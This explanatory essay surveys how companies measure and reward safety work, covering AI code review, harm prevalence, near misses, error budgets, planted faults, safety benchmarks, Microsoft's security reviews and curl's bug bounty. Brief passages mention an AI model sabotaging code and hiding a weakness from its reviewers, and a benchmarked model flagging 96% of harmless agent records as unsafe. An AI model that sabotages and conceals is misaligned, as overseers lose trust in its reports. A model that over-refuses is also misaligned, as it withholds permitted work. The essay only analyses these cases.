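Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that companies should stop requiring people to review most code. He thinks AI agents can find defects, enforce standards and explain changes to the team at least as well as people can, and more cheaply. An agent can read the whole file, its history and all the tests, then run the code and repair what it finds. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs, and code that the law requires a named person to answer for.

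Monperrus argues that human review was never as good as people assume. Earlier research at Microsoft found that reviewers mostly suggest small improvements and seldom catch deep logic errors. Developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their time reviewing code, and authors often wait more than a day for a reply. AI makes this worse, because it produces long, plausible changes faster than anyone can read them. He expects reviewers to approve such code because it looks right and the tests pass, which gives the company a false sense of safety.

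The evidence from He and colleagues supports him on both points. Approvals without comment doubled, and the visible signs of quality held steady while AI did more of the reviewing. Anthropic's check of an automated reviewer against past incidents on claude.ai also shows that AI can find faults existing processes missed.

Anthropic's Claude Code team uses several layers of automated checks and AI review, and asks for human approval depending on the risk of a change, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026). The team wants to spend less time on manual review without causing more incidents. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes about 90% of the tool's code, and that the team says nobody keeps a complete picture of it in mind. One pull request went through more than fifty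 rounds of review overnight, which no human reviewer would have done.

Some of Monperrus's evidence is less direct. He points out that agents went from solving under 2% of the problems in SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, to more than 70% in about two years. Those problems come with a description of the fault and tests that show whether the repair works, whereas a reviewer has to notice a fault that nobody has described, sometimes in a change that passes every test. SWE-bench does not measure this ability, though agents may well be better than people at it too.

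The best argument against Monperrus's position, which he discusses himself, is that an AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code. Suppose an agent misses 20% of serious faults. A second agent that also misses 20% would cut this to 4% if its mistakes were unrelated to the first agent's, but a copy that misses the same faults would leave it at 20%. A person who misses half of all faults, but makes unrelated mistakes, would cut it to 10%. A mediocre human reviewer can therefore add more than an excellent AI reviewer that misses the same faults as the first agent. Monperrus suggests using several agents built on different models and training them to say when they are unsure. Many companies do not yet take such care. In a survey reported by Kerner, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote, and only 14% said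 theirs had clear and consistent standards for reviewing AI-written code.

Independent review matters most if the AI itself might be the danger, as when a company relies on code review to guard against sabotage by its own models. A model that had hidden a weakness in the code could not be trusted to report it.

Monperrus is persuasive about routine changes with good tests, where a fault shows up quickly and engineers can undo it. His case is weaker for a change like Daniel's, where a fault could harm children for months before anyone noticed. But a tired reviewer who approves that change unread doesn't protect the children either. A company with limited reviewing time would probably do better to let agents handle most changes and give people enough time to read the dangerous ones carefully.

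This would make the remaining human work even harder to see in a count. Ruth might go from 60 reviews a month to ten, each taking a morning. Somebody would also have to decide which changes need human review, and write and update the instructions that tell the agents what to look for. Some of the developers Newman and colleagues interviewed already lacked the time to maintain such instructions. If Ruth does this well, the agents will catch more faults and the queue will get shorter, and the dashboard will show that Daniel is merging more changes.

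## Measuring risk reduction directly

Ruth's company could try to measure the harm her reviews and tests prevent, instead of counting the reviews and tests themselves. Social media companies, mines, construction firms and the operators of large websites have tried something similar. Their methods work well for some harms and fail for others.

### Prevalence and held-back groups

Prevalence is the share of all activity that involves a particular harm. Meta's *Prevalence* explains how the company calculates it for posts that break the rules of Facebook and Instagram:

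prevalence = estimated views of violating content ÷ estimated views of all content

Meta samples views, and reviewers label the post shown in each one. The result is a range, such as 18 to 20 violating views in every 10,000. Meta counts views because one post might reach nobody and another a million people.

Prevalence reflects work that a count of removed posts would miss. If an engineer redesigns the comment box and people write less abuse, moderators have fewer posts to remove and may look less productive, but the prevalence of abuse falls.

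A fall in prevalence doesn't show that enforcement caused it, because people may have been less angry that month. To measure the effect of enforcement, Meta leaves a small share of violating posts up for a while and compares them with the rest. The delay is up to seven days according to one version of Meta's page explaining this, and up to 28 days according to another. Meta never delays action on severe violations such as images of child exploitation.

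In an invented example, an engineer at a parents' forum builds a filter for abusive posts. The forum applies it to a random 99% of posts and leaves the other 1% unfiltered for a week. Reviewers label 20,000 views from each group and find 40 abusive views in the filtered group and 120 in the held-back group. With 50 million views a week,

abusive views averted = (120 − 40) ÷ 20,000 × 50,000,000 = 200,000 a week

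Allowing for sampling error, the true figure is between about 140,000 and 260,000. The engineer can cite this estimate at her next review, and her manager no longer has to guess what would have happened without the filter. However, the method exposed people to harmful posts that were held back from the filter, so it doesn't suit severe harms.

An AI company can often measure risk reduction without showing users dangerous replies. Ruth could take 10,000 questions that parents have asked, put them to the chatbot as it was before and after her fixes, and have pharmacists grade both sets of replies. If the old version gives 40 dangerous replies and the new one gives eight, her fixes prevent about 64 dangerous replies a day at 20,000 questions a day.

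Labelling mistakes matter more as a harm gets rarer. Suppose 20 views in 10,000 are abusive, and reviewers find all of them but wrongly flag ten harmless ones, so they report 30. If an engineer then halves the real number and reviewers still wrongly flag ten, they report 20, and the 50% reduction looks like 33%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes using language models to label samples, so that a platform can update its figures often enough to see whether a change worked. Cheap labels allow larger samples, but these do not correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

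Companies can also lower prevalence without reducing harm, for example by narrowing their definition of abuse or pushing abuse into places they do not measure. The University of Michigan's *Assessment of Discoverability Metrics for Harmful Content* therefore judges such metrics on "robustness to strategic actors" as well as on accuracy and consistency. Meta's prevalence figure leaves out private conversations, and it gives a mild insult the same weight as a death threat if both break the same rule. For very rare violations, Meta can only report an upper limit, such as four views in 10,000. An engineer who cut the actual rate from two views in 10,000 to one would probably see no change in the reported figure.

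### Near misses and leading indicators

If a harm is too rare to sample, a company can measure the conditions that usually precede it. These measures, such as audit results or overdue repairs, are called leading indicators. Lagging indicators, such as injuries and crashes, measure harm that has already occurred. Near misses have already occurred but may also indicate a risk of something worse.

Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020), in *Lagging or leading?*, tested this on 24,910 US mines between 2006 and 2017. Mines must by law report events such as roof falls and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes, even if nobody gets hurt. Among mines with the same number of working hours, each extra near miss of this kind was associated with 3% higher odds of a fatal event the next year, so ten extra would be associated with odds about a third higher. The mines had only 413 fatal events in 12 years,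 so even a mine with many near misses would probably have none the following year.

The study adjusted for hours worked but not for the type of mine. Some kinds of mining may produce more of both near misses and deaths. If so, near misses would still help an inspector decide which mines to visit, but they wouldn't show that a manager who reduces them also prevents deaths. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) also found that less serious incidents can predict deaths in a later year, but it used the same federal records.

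Construction firms have had less success with a broader measure, the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), which is the number of injuries needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours of work. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) analysed 15 years of records from ten companies. It concluded that 96% to 98% of the variation in the rate was random, and found no association between the rate and deaths.

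They also show how little we can learn from one year's figure. A company with seven injuries in 980,000 hours has a rate of 1.4, and a company with 24 in six million hours has a rate of 0.8. The difference could easily be luck, even though the first rate is nearly twice the second, because the first company's true rate could be anywhere from 0.69 to 2.95 and the second's from 0.54 to 1.19.

Both studies can be right, because ten companies may have too few deaths to reveal a link as weak as the one in the mines. TRIR also counts a cut that needs four stitches the same as a death, and omits a falling beam that misses everyone. Cut fingers and crane collapses have different causes, so reducing one doesn't necessarily reduce the other. Near misses are more useful if they share a cause with the accident the company wants to prevent.

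A passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington on 29 January 2025, killing all 67 people aboard. Michigan Public (2025) reports that investigators found 15,214 earlier close encounters between helicopters and commercial planes near the airport in just over three years. In 85 of them, or about one every two weeks, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. According to FlightGlobal, the figures came from a voluntary reporting system that the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), could have used at any time.

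The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that the FAA had neither analysed this data sufficiently nor acted in time, according to its *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*. The NTSB named a helicopter route too close to a runway's approach path as part of the probable cause. Officials had reviewed the near-collisions case by case, Gizmodo reports. A single encounter shows only that two aircraft missed each other, while plotting all 85 on a map might reveal a badly placed route. But the crash alone can't show how well such counts predict collisions, because investigators chose this airport after the accident, and other airports might have similar counts and no crash.

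Counts of reports also depend on people's willingness to report. As'ad (2026), in *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care*, points out that hospital leaders cannot tell whether a rise in reports means worse safety or more reporting. In the mining data, mines reported 67% more near misses in the year after a fatal event, but their injury counts did not change significantly. Managers had probably started reporting more carefully, since injuries should also have risen if the mines had become more dangerous.

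Leading indicators have a similar problem. Yorio and colleagues describe a study by Lingard and others in which the number of safety talks and audit results at one large infrastructure project predicted later injuries. Injuries also predicted later talks, presumably because managers responded to the injuries. A high number of talks may therefore indicate either a safe site or a dangerous one.

Ruth's company could avoid some of this by counting its near misses automatically. If the chatbot has two safeguards, the company can log every dangerous reply that the first one misses and the second one catches. That count doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report, though it leaves out replies that get past both.

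### Error budgets

Site reliability engineering, an approach to running large services that began at Google, gives each service a permitted amount of failure. A team first agrees on a target, such as being available 99.9% of the time. The remaining 0.1% is its error budget:

(1 − 0.999) × 30 days × 24 hours × 60 minutes = 43.2 minutes a month

If a bad release takes the service down for half an hour, the team has 13.2 minutes of its budget left. It can keep releasing features until the budget runs out. A team that follows the method strictly then stops releasing features and works on reliability until it is back within the target.

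Everyone agrees to this rule before any dispute arises, so reliability engineers don't have to persuade a product manager to delay a particular launch. Many ethics workers spend their time on that kind of persuasion. The rule gives reliability engineers authority, and it gives preventive work a number that product teams care about, because every outage prevented leaves more of the budget for launches.

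The same target would be far too loose for the medicines chatbot, which could meet it while giving 20 dangerous replies a day. A target of 99.9999% would allow about one every 50 days, but checking it would require grading millions of replies.

An average can also hide a group of people for whom the service always fails. If one question in 1,000 concerns premature babies and the chatbot gets all of those wrong, it can still meet a 99.9% target. Ruth's company would need a separate budget for each high-risk group.

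Monitoring software can't detect a wrong dose in a reply the way it detects an outage, so a team that checks fewer replies could find fewer errors and appear to have more of its safety budget left. The budget therefore works only if someone outside the team decides how many replies to check.

### Planted faults

Code review records don't show whether an approval was careful or careless. A company can find out by planting faults and counting how many a reviewer catches. It can do the same for automated tests with mutation testing, in which software makes thousands of small changes to a program, such as replacing "less than" with "greater than", and checks whether a test fails each time.

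Planted faults can also help estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose a company plants 20 faults in a product, and reviewers find 15 of them, or 75%, along with 30 real faults. If real and planted faults are equally hard to find, those 30 are also about 75% of the real faults, so the product had about 40 and about ten remain.

That assumption is often wrong, because people tend to plant faults they already know how to find. A test full of swapped symbols gives little evidence of whether Ruth would notice that the chatbot confuses a mother's age with her son's. Small samples also make the estimate imprecise. A reviewer who catches 15 of 20 faults might have a true detection rate anywhere between 53% and 89%, so the company should not rank her below a colleague who caught 17.

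Counting only the faults caught would also reward a reviewer who rejects everything. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a similar flaw in R-Judge, a benchmark (a standard test) that asks AI models to decide whether records of other AI agents' behaviour are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines recall, the share of unsafe records a model flags, with precision, the share of its flags that are correct:

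F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Unsafe records make up 52.7% of the test, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, for an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsafe records and the share of safe records that a model gets right. The program would score 0.5 on it, the same as guessing.

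A company that plants faults should therefore include sound changes too, and count how many a reviewer wrongly blocks. It must also remove every planted fault before release and keep reviewers from learning which changes are tests. Even so, this is one of the few measures that can credit Ruth for reading a sound change closely and approving it without comment.

### Returns on ethics and security spending

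Managers who compare projects by their financial return may ask for the same figure for safety work:

return = (expected loss averted − cost) ÷ cost

The earlier estimates of what Ruth's dose test was worth, $400,000 and $50,000, differ only in the assumed risk without the test. If the test cost $50,000, the return is 700% on the first estimate and zero on the second.

The return also depends on whose losses the company counts. If the chatbot harms a child and the parents never learn why, the company may lose nothing. Counting only the company's money would then give the test a return of −100%. Security spending fits the formula better, because a company usually bears much of the loss when its data is stolen, although its customers bear some too.

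Comparisons can make the estimate more reliable, though even Healy and Malhotra's data on US counties gave only a wide range for the benefit of disaster preparedness. A company that only needs to choose between two safety projects can sometimes do so without estimating how likely or harmful an accident is. If two tests cost the same and address the same overdoses, but one catches 80% of them and the other 40%, the first prevents twice as much harm.

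### What happened when companies adopted ethics metrics

In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) give the best account of what such measures change inside a company. Between February and July 2023, they interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies, including three social media companies. Most were engineers or product managers, and 21 worked on ethics full time.

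The ethics teams first built measures for one product at a time, then added the useful ones to company-wide tools. At some companies, they put fairness and toxicity measures into the A/B testing platform, where engineers show two versions of a product to different users and compare the results. Engineers testing a new feature then automatically saw its effect on fairness next to its effect on business metrics. This made ethics testing a normal part of the job, and the ethics team no longer had to approach each product team separately.

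The teams had to simplify their measurements. A global company might have hundreds of groups of users to compare, more than an engineer can take in at a glance, so one team worked on summary measures, such as how much performance varied between groups. Some companies had no data on users' race or gender. Their ethics teams used language, region or postcode instead, or tried to reduce differences between individual users and hoped that this would reduce differences between groups.

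Engineers could still ignore the result. One interviewee said of a fairness measure on the testing platform that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another". Measuring a problem required little from product teams, but fixing it could mean delaying a launch or removing a feature. An applied scientist at a company with well-defined release procedures was told the product would ship in three months whatever the ethics team found.

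Ethics workers often got fixes made by presenting them as responses to regulation or a public crisis, or as improvements in product quality, but this narrowed what they worked on. One participant's team moved from explaining AI decisions to users towards legal compliance. An engineer wanted to promote better local civic content, but the product team objected that this "little sliver of content" would not advance its main goals. A product manager said there was almost no way to get fairness work done if it addressed no near-term legal risk and required major sacrifices in the product. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the most basic version that a company can release.

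The ethics teams also gave priority to widely used products, partly because they could cite the number of people affected when they asked for resources. A problem that ruins a product for 5,000 people can easily get lower priority than one that slightly annoys five million.

The interviews don't show that the metrics caused this narrowing. Product goals and the fear of lawsuits might have caused it without any metric, and the metrics may have protected some work that companies would otherwise have dropped. Some participants sincerely believed that ethical AI and good product quality were largely the same, or thought that product managers should make the final decision. The researchers relied on participants' accounts and didn't examine launch records.

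They recommend checking whether a measure changes anything by recording how often a product update exceeds the limit on a bias measure and how often managers approve the update anyway. If 20 updates exceed the limit in a year and managers approve 18 of them, the measure is used routinely but has little influence. The record would also help an ethics worker whose advice managers had overruled, by showing that she had found the problem.

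### When a safety score measures something else

A safety score can improve for reasons that have nothing to do with safety work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined this for the safety benchmarks that AI companies and researchers use. They gave each model a general capability score by combining its results on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, weighted so that the scores varied as much as possible between models. This score captured about 71% of the variation in test results among 26 chat models. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the capability ranking, where 100% means the same order and −100% the reverse.

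| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not relying on stereotypes | −37% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −67% |

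For comparison, the capability tests correlated with each other at about 68% on average, so the first three benchmarks behave much like additional capability tests. A company could train a larger model, do no safety work, and announce progress on "ethics" or "truthfulness", which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. On sycophancy, however, more capable models did worse.

A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. If a more capable chatbot gives fewer wrong doses, children are safer, whatever caused the improvement. The correlation matters when a company decides whom to credit. Suppose a new model scores 82 on a safety test and the old one scored 70. If other models as capable as the new one average 80 without safety work, the safety team can claim about two points of the 12-point rise. Conversely, a team that keeps sycophancy from rising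 as a model becomes more capable has achieved a lot, even though the sycophancy score stays the same.

Later research has supported the main finding and found new problems. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) compared 56 benchmarks on 53 models and found that safety benchmarks with the same label often rank models differently, so two tests of "bias" may measure different things. Scores on the version of BBQ that measures accuracy tracked scores on reasoning tests more closely than they tracked scores on other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had warned about a version of BBQ in 2024, yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in companies' recent model releases.

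Wang and colleagues found similar disagreement among tests for AI agents. Of the 18 models they compared on three benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B scored best at not completing harmful tasks but worst at recognising harmless records, flagging 96% of them as unsafe. The score for harmful tasks measures how much of each task a model completes, so a model can do well by refusing or by being unable to finish. The researchers also corrected an error of their own. Two of the benchmarks had seemed negatively correlated when they compared seven models (−0.64), but the correlation was 0.02 with 18.

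Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only known risks and 79% rely mainly on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity. They suggest multiplying a model's failure rate on each kind of request by how often people make that request. A model that fails 5% of tests on a subject that comes up in one question in 100 will fail about five times in 10,000 questions. If it fails 20% of tests on a subject that comes up once in 10,000 questions, it will fail about once in 50,000. Fixing the first problem prevents more failures, but the second may still be more urgent if each failure could kill someone.

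*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concludes that capability and safety only partly improve together. Training aimed specifically at safety made agents much less vulnerable than general improvements would predict. A company can therefore measure what this training contributes by comparing models of similar capability with and without it.

### Which measure suits which harm

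The choice of measure depends mainly on how often a harm happens and whether anyone notices it.

| Harm | Example | Most useful measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and obvious | A service goes down | Error budget | Averages hide badly affected groups |
| Frequent but easy to miss | Wrong doses, abusive posts | Prevalence, with a comparison group | Depends on labels and definitions |
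| Rare, with visible warnings | An aircraft collision | Near misses that share its cause | Depends on who reports them |
| Rare, with hidden warnings | Sabotaged code, a stolen model | Planted faults and practice attacks | Cover only the dangers people imagine |
| Never seen before | A new kind of catastrophe | None that counts harm averted | No past rate to compare with |

Some work can move up the table when someone finds a way to measure it. Wrong doses were easy to miss until Ruth built a test for them, and now the company can count them every night. But the person who makes a harm measurable may get little credit, because the first result is usually more known problems.

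Risk reduction remains hard to measure for rare catastrophes because every measure fails at once. Suppose a security team says it has halved the yearly risk of a model theft, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. Even decades without a theft would barely distinguish the two rates. The company can't leave some of its best models unguarded as a comparison group. It may not find out about near misses, such as a thief who gives up. Any estimate of financial return would rest on guesses about both the probability of a theft and the resulting loss.

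The team can still test parts of its defence. If three layers of security each stop 90% of practice attacks, and they fail independently, only one attack in 1,000 should get through. But if one administrator's password opens all three, anybody who steals it will get through every time. Tests of each layer on its own won't reveal this, and a practice attack on all three will reveal it only if somebody tries the password. An engineer who finds and removes the shared password may have done more for the company's security than anybody else that year, but each layer will still stop 90% of practice attacks, the same as before.

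## Changing how contributions are judged and rewarded

No productivity metric counts the work of the engineer who removed the shared password, so she gets credit only if her managers ask about such work, understand it and have the power to reward it. Employers have tried to make this more likely by changing review forms, bonuses, job structures and launch rules. They have rarely compared the results with those of teams that kept the old system.

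### Security in every Microsoft review

According to Quartz, Microsoft said in early 2024 that Russian state-sponsored hackers had used stolen information to get into its source code and internal systems. That May, Microsoft announced in *Security above all else* (2024) that it was putting security ahead of all other features and tying part of senior leaders' pay to progress on security plans and milestones.

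The company then extended the idea to all employees, whose performance reviews now include a "Security Core Priority", according to Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus*. Technical staff must show that they considered security from the start of a design, followed established practices and made products secure by default, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Microsoft security performance reviews employees top priority*.

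A required security entry prevents one common loss of credit. An engineer who spent a month closing a security hole has a place to write about it, and her manager has to read it. But if all ten people on a team write that they finished the training and followed the rules, the entry won't help their manager tell them apart. Ruth's dose test also might not count, because the entry covers only security and her test protects children from bad advice rather than the company from attackers.

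For executives, the share of pay tied to security matters. Quartz reports that the Microsoft board's pay committee added a cybersecurity category for the 2025 financial year, and that 70% of the chief executive's annual cash incentive typically depends on financial targets. Suppose an executive's $5 million cash bonus depends 70% on financial goals and 10% on security goals. Missing half the security goals would cost the executive $250,000, while missing half the financial goals would cost $1.75 million. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe's Collison brings 'deep expertise in technology'*, reports that chief executive Satya Nadella's pay dipped to $90.6 million because of weaker Xbox revenue.

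Microsoft has since published several progress reports. In the first, the company said it had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on the programme and that senior leaders checked progress every week, according to TechRepublic. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) specified that those engineers had worked for 11 months, or about 31,000 years of work. By then, 50,000 employees had taken part in a security academy and 22,000 had received a toolkit for designing secure products, according to CIO Dive. Chambers's *Microsoft makes 'steady progress' with Secure Future Initiative* quotes the company's head of security, who described "steady progress in every area" in the November 2025 report.

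Microsoft's *Operationalizing security* argues that companies should measure a security programme in "execution, not in policies". But years of work and training places are inputs, a finished toolkit is an output, and none of them shows whether attackers now find it harder to break in. Even a clear fall in break-ins would not show that the reviews had helped, because Microsoft introduced them for everyone at about the same time as new tools, training and a governance council. If it had introduced the reviews in half its divisions first, it could have compared the two halves a year later by having the same red team attack both.

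### Pay tied to injury rates

Factories and construction firms have rewarded low injury rates for much longer. The danger is that workers can also earn the reward by hiding injuries. If each member of a 20-person crew gets $500 for a quarter with no reported injuries, a worker who reports a cut hand costs the crew $10,000.

Companies can hide a lot of injuries. *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) compared official injury logs with medical claims for 38 companies on a large construction site in the United States. The companies had recorded 3.11 injuries per 100 workers but should have recorded another 10.90. Companies with a poor safety climate left out 81% of recordable injuries, compared with 47% for those with a good one.

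That study did not test whether bonuses were to blame, and there is little direct evidence about them. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) that 22% of American manufacturers rewarded low injury rates. Experts and industry officials told the office that such rewards may discourage reporting. However, only two of the six studies the office identified had examined whether the rewards affected reporting, and neither found an effect. This is weak evidence that the bonuses are harmless, because a study that relies on reported injuries can easily miss unreported ones. Hallowell and colleagues' figures also imply that a bonus tied to one year's injury rate would mostly reward luck.

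The incentive would be stronger at an AI company that paid a bonus for few safety incidents, because Ruth's manager could earn it by giving her less time for testing. As with a safety error budget, someone outside the team would have to decide how many replies to check.

### Paying for each fault found

A company can avoid rewarding silence by paying people for the problems they report, as bug bounties do for security flaws. Curl, a free program for transferring data, had one of the best-documented bounties. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *The pressure* that curl has perhaps 30 billion installations, on devices from phones to kitchen equipment.

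curl's bug bounty began in April 2019 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,150 each. For years, more than 15% of the reports described a real vulnerability. In 2025, amid a surge of worthless AI-written reports, that share fell below 5%. Assuming each report takes two hours to check, the time curl's volunteers and staff spent per real vulnerability rose from about 13 hours to more than 40.

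The payment gave people a reason to send in weak reports. Sending one makes financial sense if

probability of payment × payment > cost of writing the report

A report with a 2% chance of earning $1,000 is worth $20 on average to its sender. That is far too little for two days of research, but plenty for a few minutes with an AI model, especially since someone else has to check it.

According to LWN, a Linux news site, Stenberg tried other remedies before he stopped paying for reports. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Reporters he banned could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped, but not enough. Curl ended the bounty on 31 January 2026.

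Reports fell substantially at first. By April, curl was receiving them at about twice the 2025 rate, even though it paid nothing for them, and 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). In the time it had taken to receive 100 reports with fewer than five real vulnerabilities in 2025, curl now received about 200 with about 31.

It is less clear whether ending the payments improved the reports, because other things changed too. Curl moved from HackerOne, a platform for handling such reports, to GitHub for a month and then moved back, and by April nearly all reporters were using AI, with much better results than before. In a partial comparison from HackerOne, the number of reports to other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly over the year before the closure, while curl's rose sharply.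 Payment alone therefore cannot explain curl's increase, though Stenberg suspected it was a large part of the reason.

The work remained unmanageable even as reports improved, because somebody still had to verify each claim, write a fix, work out when the fault first appeared and explain it to the public. Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* that about ten new reports arrived each day for several days in late October, and that sorting them took up most of his week. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) announced that curl would handle low- and medium-severity faults in public so that more people could share the work. He complained that AI models were combining the program's options in ways that almost nobody would use, and that reporters treated every resulting oddity as a vulnerability.

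A count of faults can also exaggerate their importance. In November, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl a list of 45 claimed vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own analysis rated 44 of them low and one medium. A company that paid per fault would pay 45 times for that list and once for Ruth's discovery about children's doses.

An AI company that wants to reward fault-finding would do better to pay according to a fault's severity, once someone independent has confirmed it. It should also give the people who confirm faults time and credit for that work, or they will lose time to work that only the finder is rewarded for. It should not pay engineers for finding faults in their own code, since the most careless engineers would have the most faults to find.

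### Rotas, career ladders and launch approval

Some reforms change who does safety work or what authority they have. The simplest is a rota. Babcock and Recalde's experiments suggest that asking for volunteers can leave thankless tasks to whoever the others expect to say yes. If a team of six needs one engineer to run a two-week bias test each quarter, a rota gives each engineer one turn every 18 months. If the same woman always volunteers, she spends 12 of those 78 weeks on it, about 15% of her time.

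A rota spreads the loss of credit more fairly but does not reduce it. It could also make the tests worse, because an engineer who runs one every 18 months has to relearn it each time. The experiments did not include a rota. For work like Ruth's, which depends on knowing the pharmacists and the old faults, a team could rotate the routine runs and leave the design of the test to one person.

Separate career ladders suit people who do safety work full-time. Ruth's promotion would then depend on the quality of her tests and what colleagues learn from them, so a manager would have no reason to compare her merged changes with Daniel's. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports separating jobs in this way.

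A career ladder with few positions can leave people stuck, however. For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 practitioners from 13 companies between July and September 2023. One said that responsible-AI staff have the same conflicts with managers as other engineers, but often cannot change teams because their company has only one responsible-AI team. Some leave the company instead, taking their knowledge with them. A company could reduce this risk by letting safety engineers move to product teams and back without losing their level.

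Giving a safety team the power to approve launches changes its authority more than the credit it receives. If the team reports to its own director and has its own goals, it can refuse a launch that the product team wants. If the company judges the safety team by how many launches go out on time, the team will tend to approve them. If the company judges it only by harm after launch, the team has a reason to block almost everything, because nobody will blame it for the benefits that users missed. The goals could be fairer if the company tested the team with a mix of sound products and products with planted faults.

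Wang and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who used a compromise called a "time-box". The product team agrees to delay its launch by a fixed number of weeks and has to show that it is working on fairness or a similar concern during that time. Teams accept this more easily because they know when the delay will end. But a team can work hard for the whole period and still release a harmful product.

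Ethics workers often ask product teams to involve them from the start. A practitioner in finance said their company could not do this because it had thousands of models in development, and about 80% were trials that would never reach users. If each review takes one day, reviewing 1,000 such models early takes 1,000 days, while reviewing only the 200 about to launch takes 200. Reviewing late saves 800 days, but faults found then take more work to fix. It is the better choice only if early review would save an average of less than four days of work per launched model. A company could get some of the benefits of both approaches by reviewing only high-risk models early.

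### How reliable is expert judgement?

Even with better career ladders and review forms, somebody still has to judge how good the work was, and written evidence helps them do it. Before running a test, Ruth could record her reasons for it and what she expects to find, then later add what she found and what other people did about it. Engineers from other teams could then assess her record, since they are more likely than her manager to notice a weak test and have less reason than her friends to overlook one.

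The best evidence on how well such judges agree comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. For the benchmark, ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5. An AI model had written the proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Four researchers scored each set of three independently, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

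Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. A coin toss would give 50%. If every proposal pair has one right answer and researchers make mistakes independently, the chance that any one of them is right, *p*, follows from

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Agreement of 53% means that *p*, the chance that a judge is right, is about 62%. The majority of three such judges would be right 68% of the time. Reaching 90% would take a panel of about 25 experts, which no company can assemble for every performance review.

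Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which was 49% across all judgements afterwards, no better than before. It rose to 68% only for the 65 of 353 judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence after discussion. When such a researcher also scored the two proposals at least two points apart, agreement reached 83%, though Baig and colleagues had only 18 such pairs from the same question.

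The benchmark itself contains 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident and saw a gap of at least two points. Other researchers agree with those choices an estimated 77% of the time, based on scores drawn for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the one who made the choice. A stricter comparison, which used only researchers who had scored both proposals, gave 83% but covered just 50 of the 92 pairs. Both figures would be too optimistic for an ordinary review, because these pairs are clear cases.

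In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 20%, the text was confusing, its fit with the question was unclear, or somebody did not know about earlier research. A well-written file could prevent many of these mistakes. But 44% of disagreements arose because researchers had different expectations about what would work or weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. A clearer document would not settle those, and a company may not want it to, since some disagreement among reviewers may be useful.

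*Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) found similar disagreement in a different field of AI research. Three graduate students with experience of reviewing papers compared each pair of proposals. When they compared AI-written proposals with strong proposals based on published papers, all three gave the same answer in only 5% to 12% of cases. If they had chosen at random between "better", "worse" and "equal", they would have agreed about 11% of the time.

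Finished work may be easier to judge than a proposal, because the judges can see whether a test found anything. But they may give too much credit for a lucky result, as Baron and Hershey's students did. Together, the results suggest that managers can often tell excellent safety work from poor work, but should not let a bonus depend on fine distinctions. A company could give two engineers the same bonus if their files look close. It could also ask judges to score the files independently before they meet, say how confident they are, and send uncertain cases to more people.

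A company might prefer to have an AI model judge contributions, since a model can read every file. Claude Fable 5, the best model that Baig and colleagues tested, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, narrowly better than chance. The other models did no better than chance. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) reports a November rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

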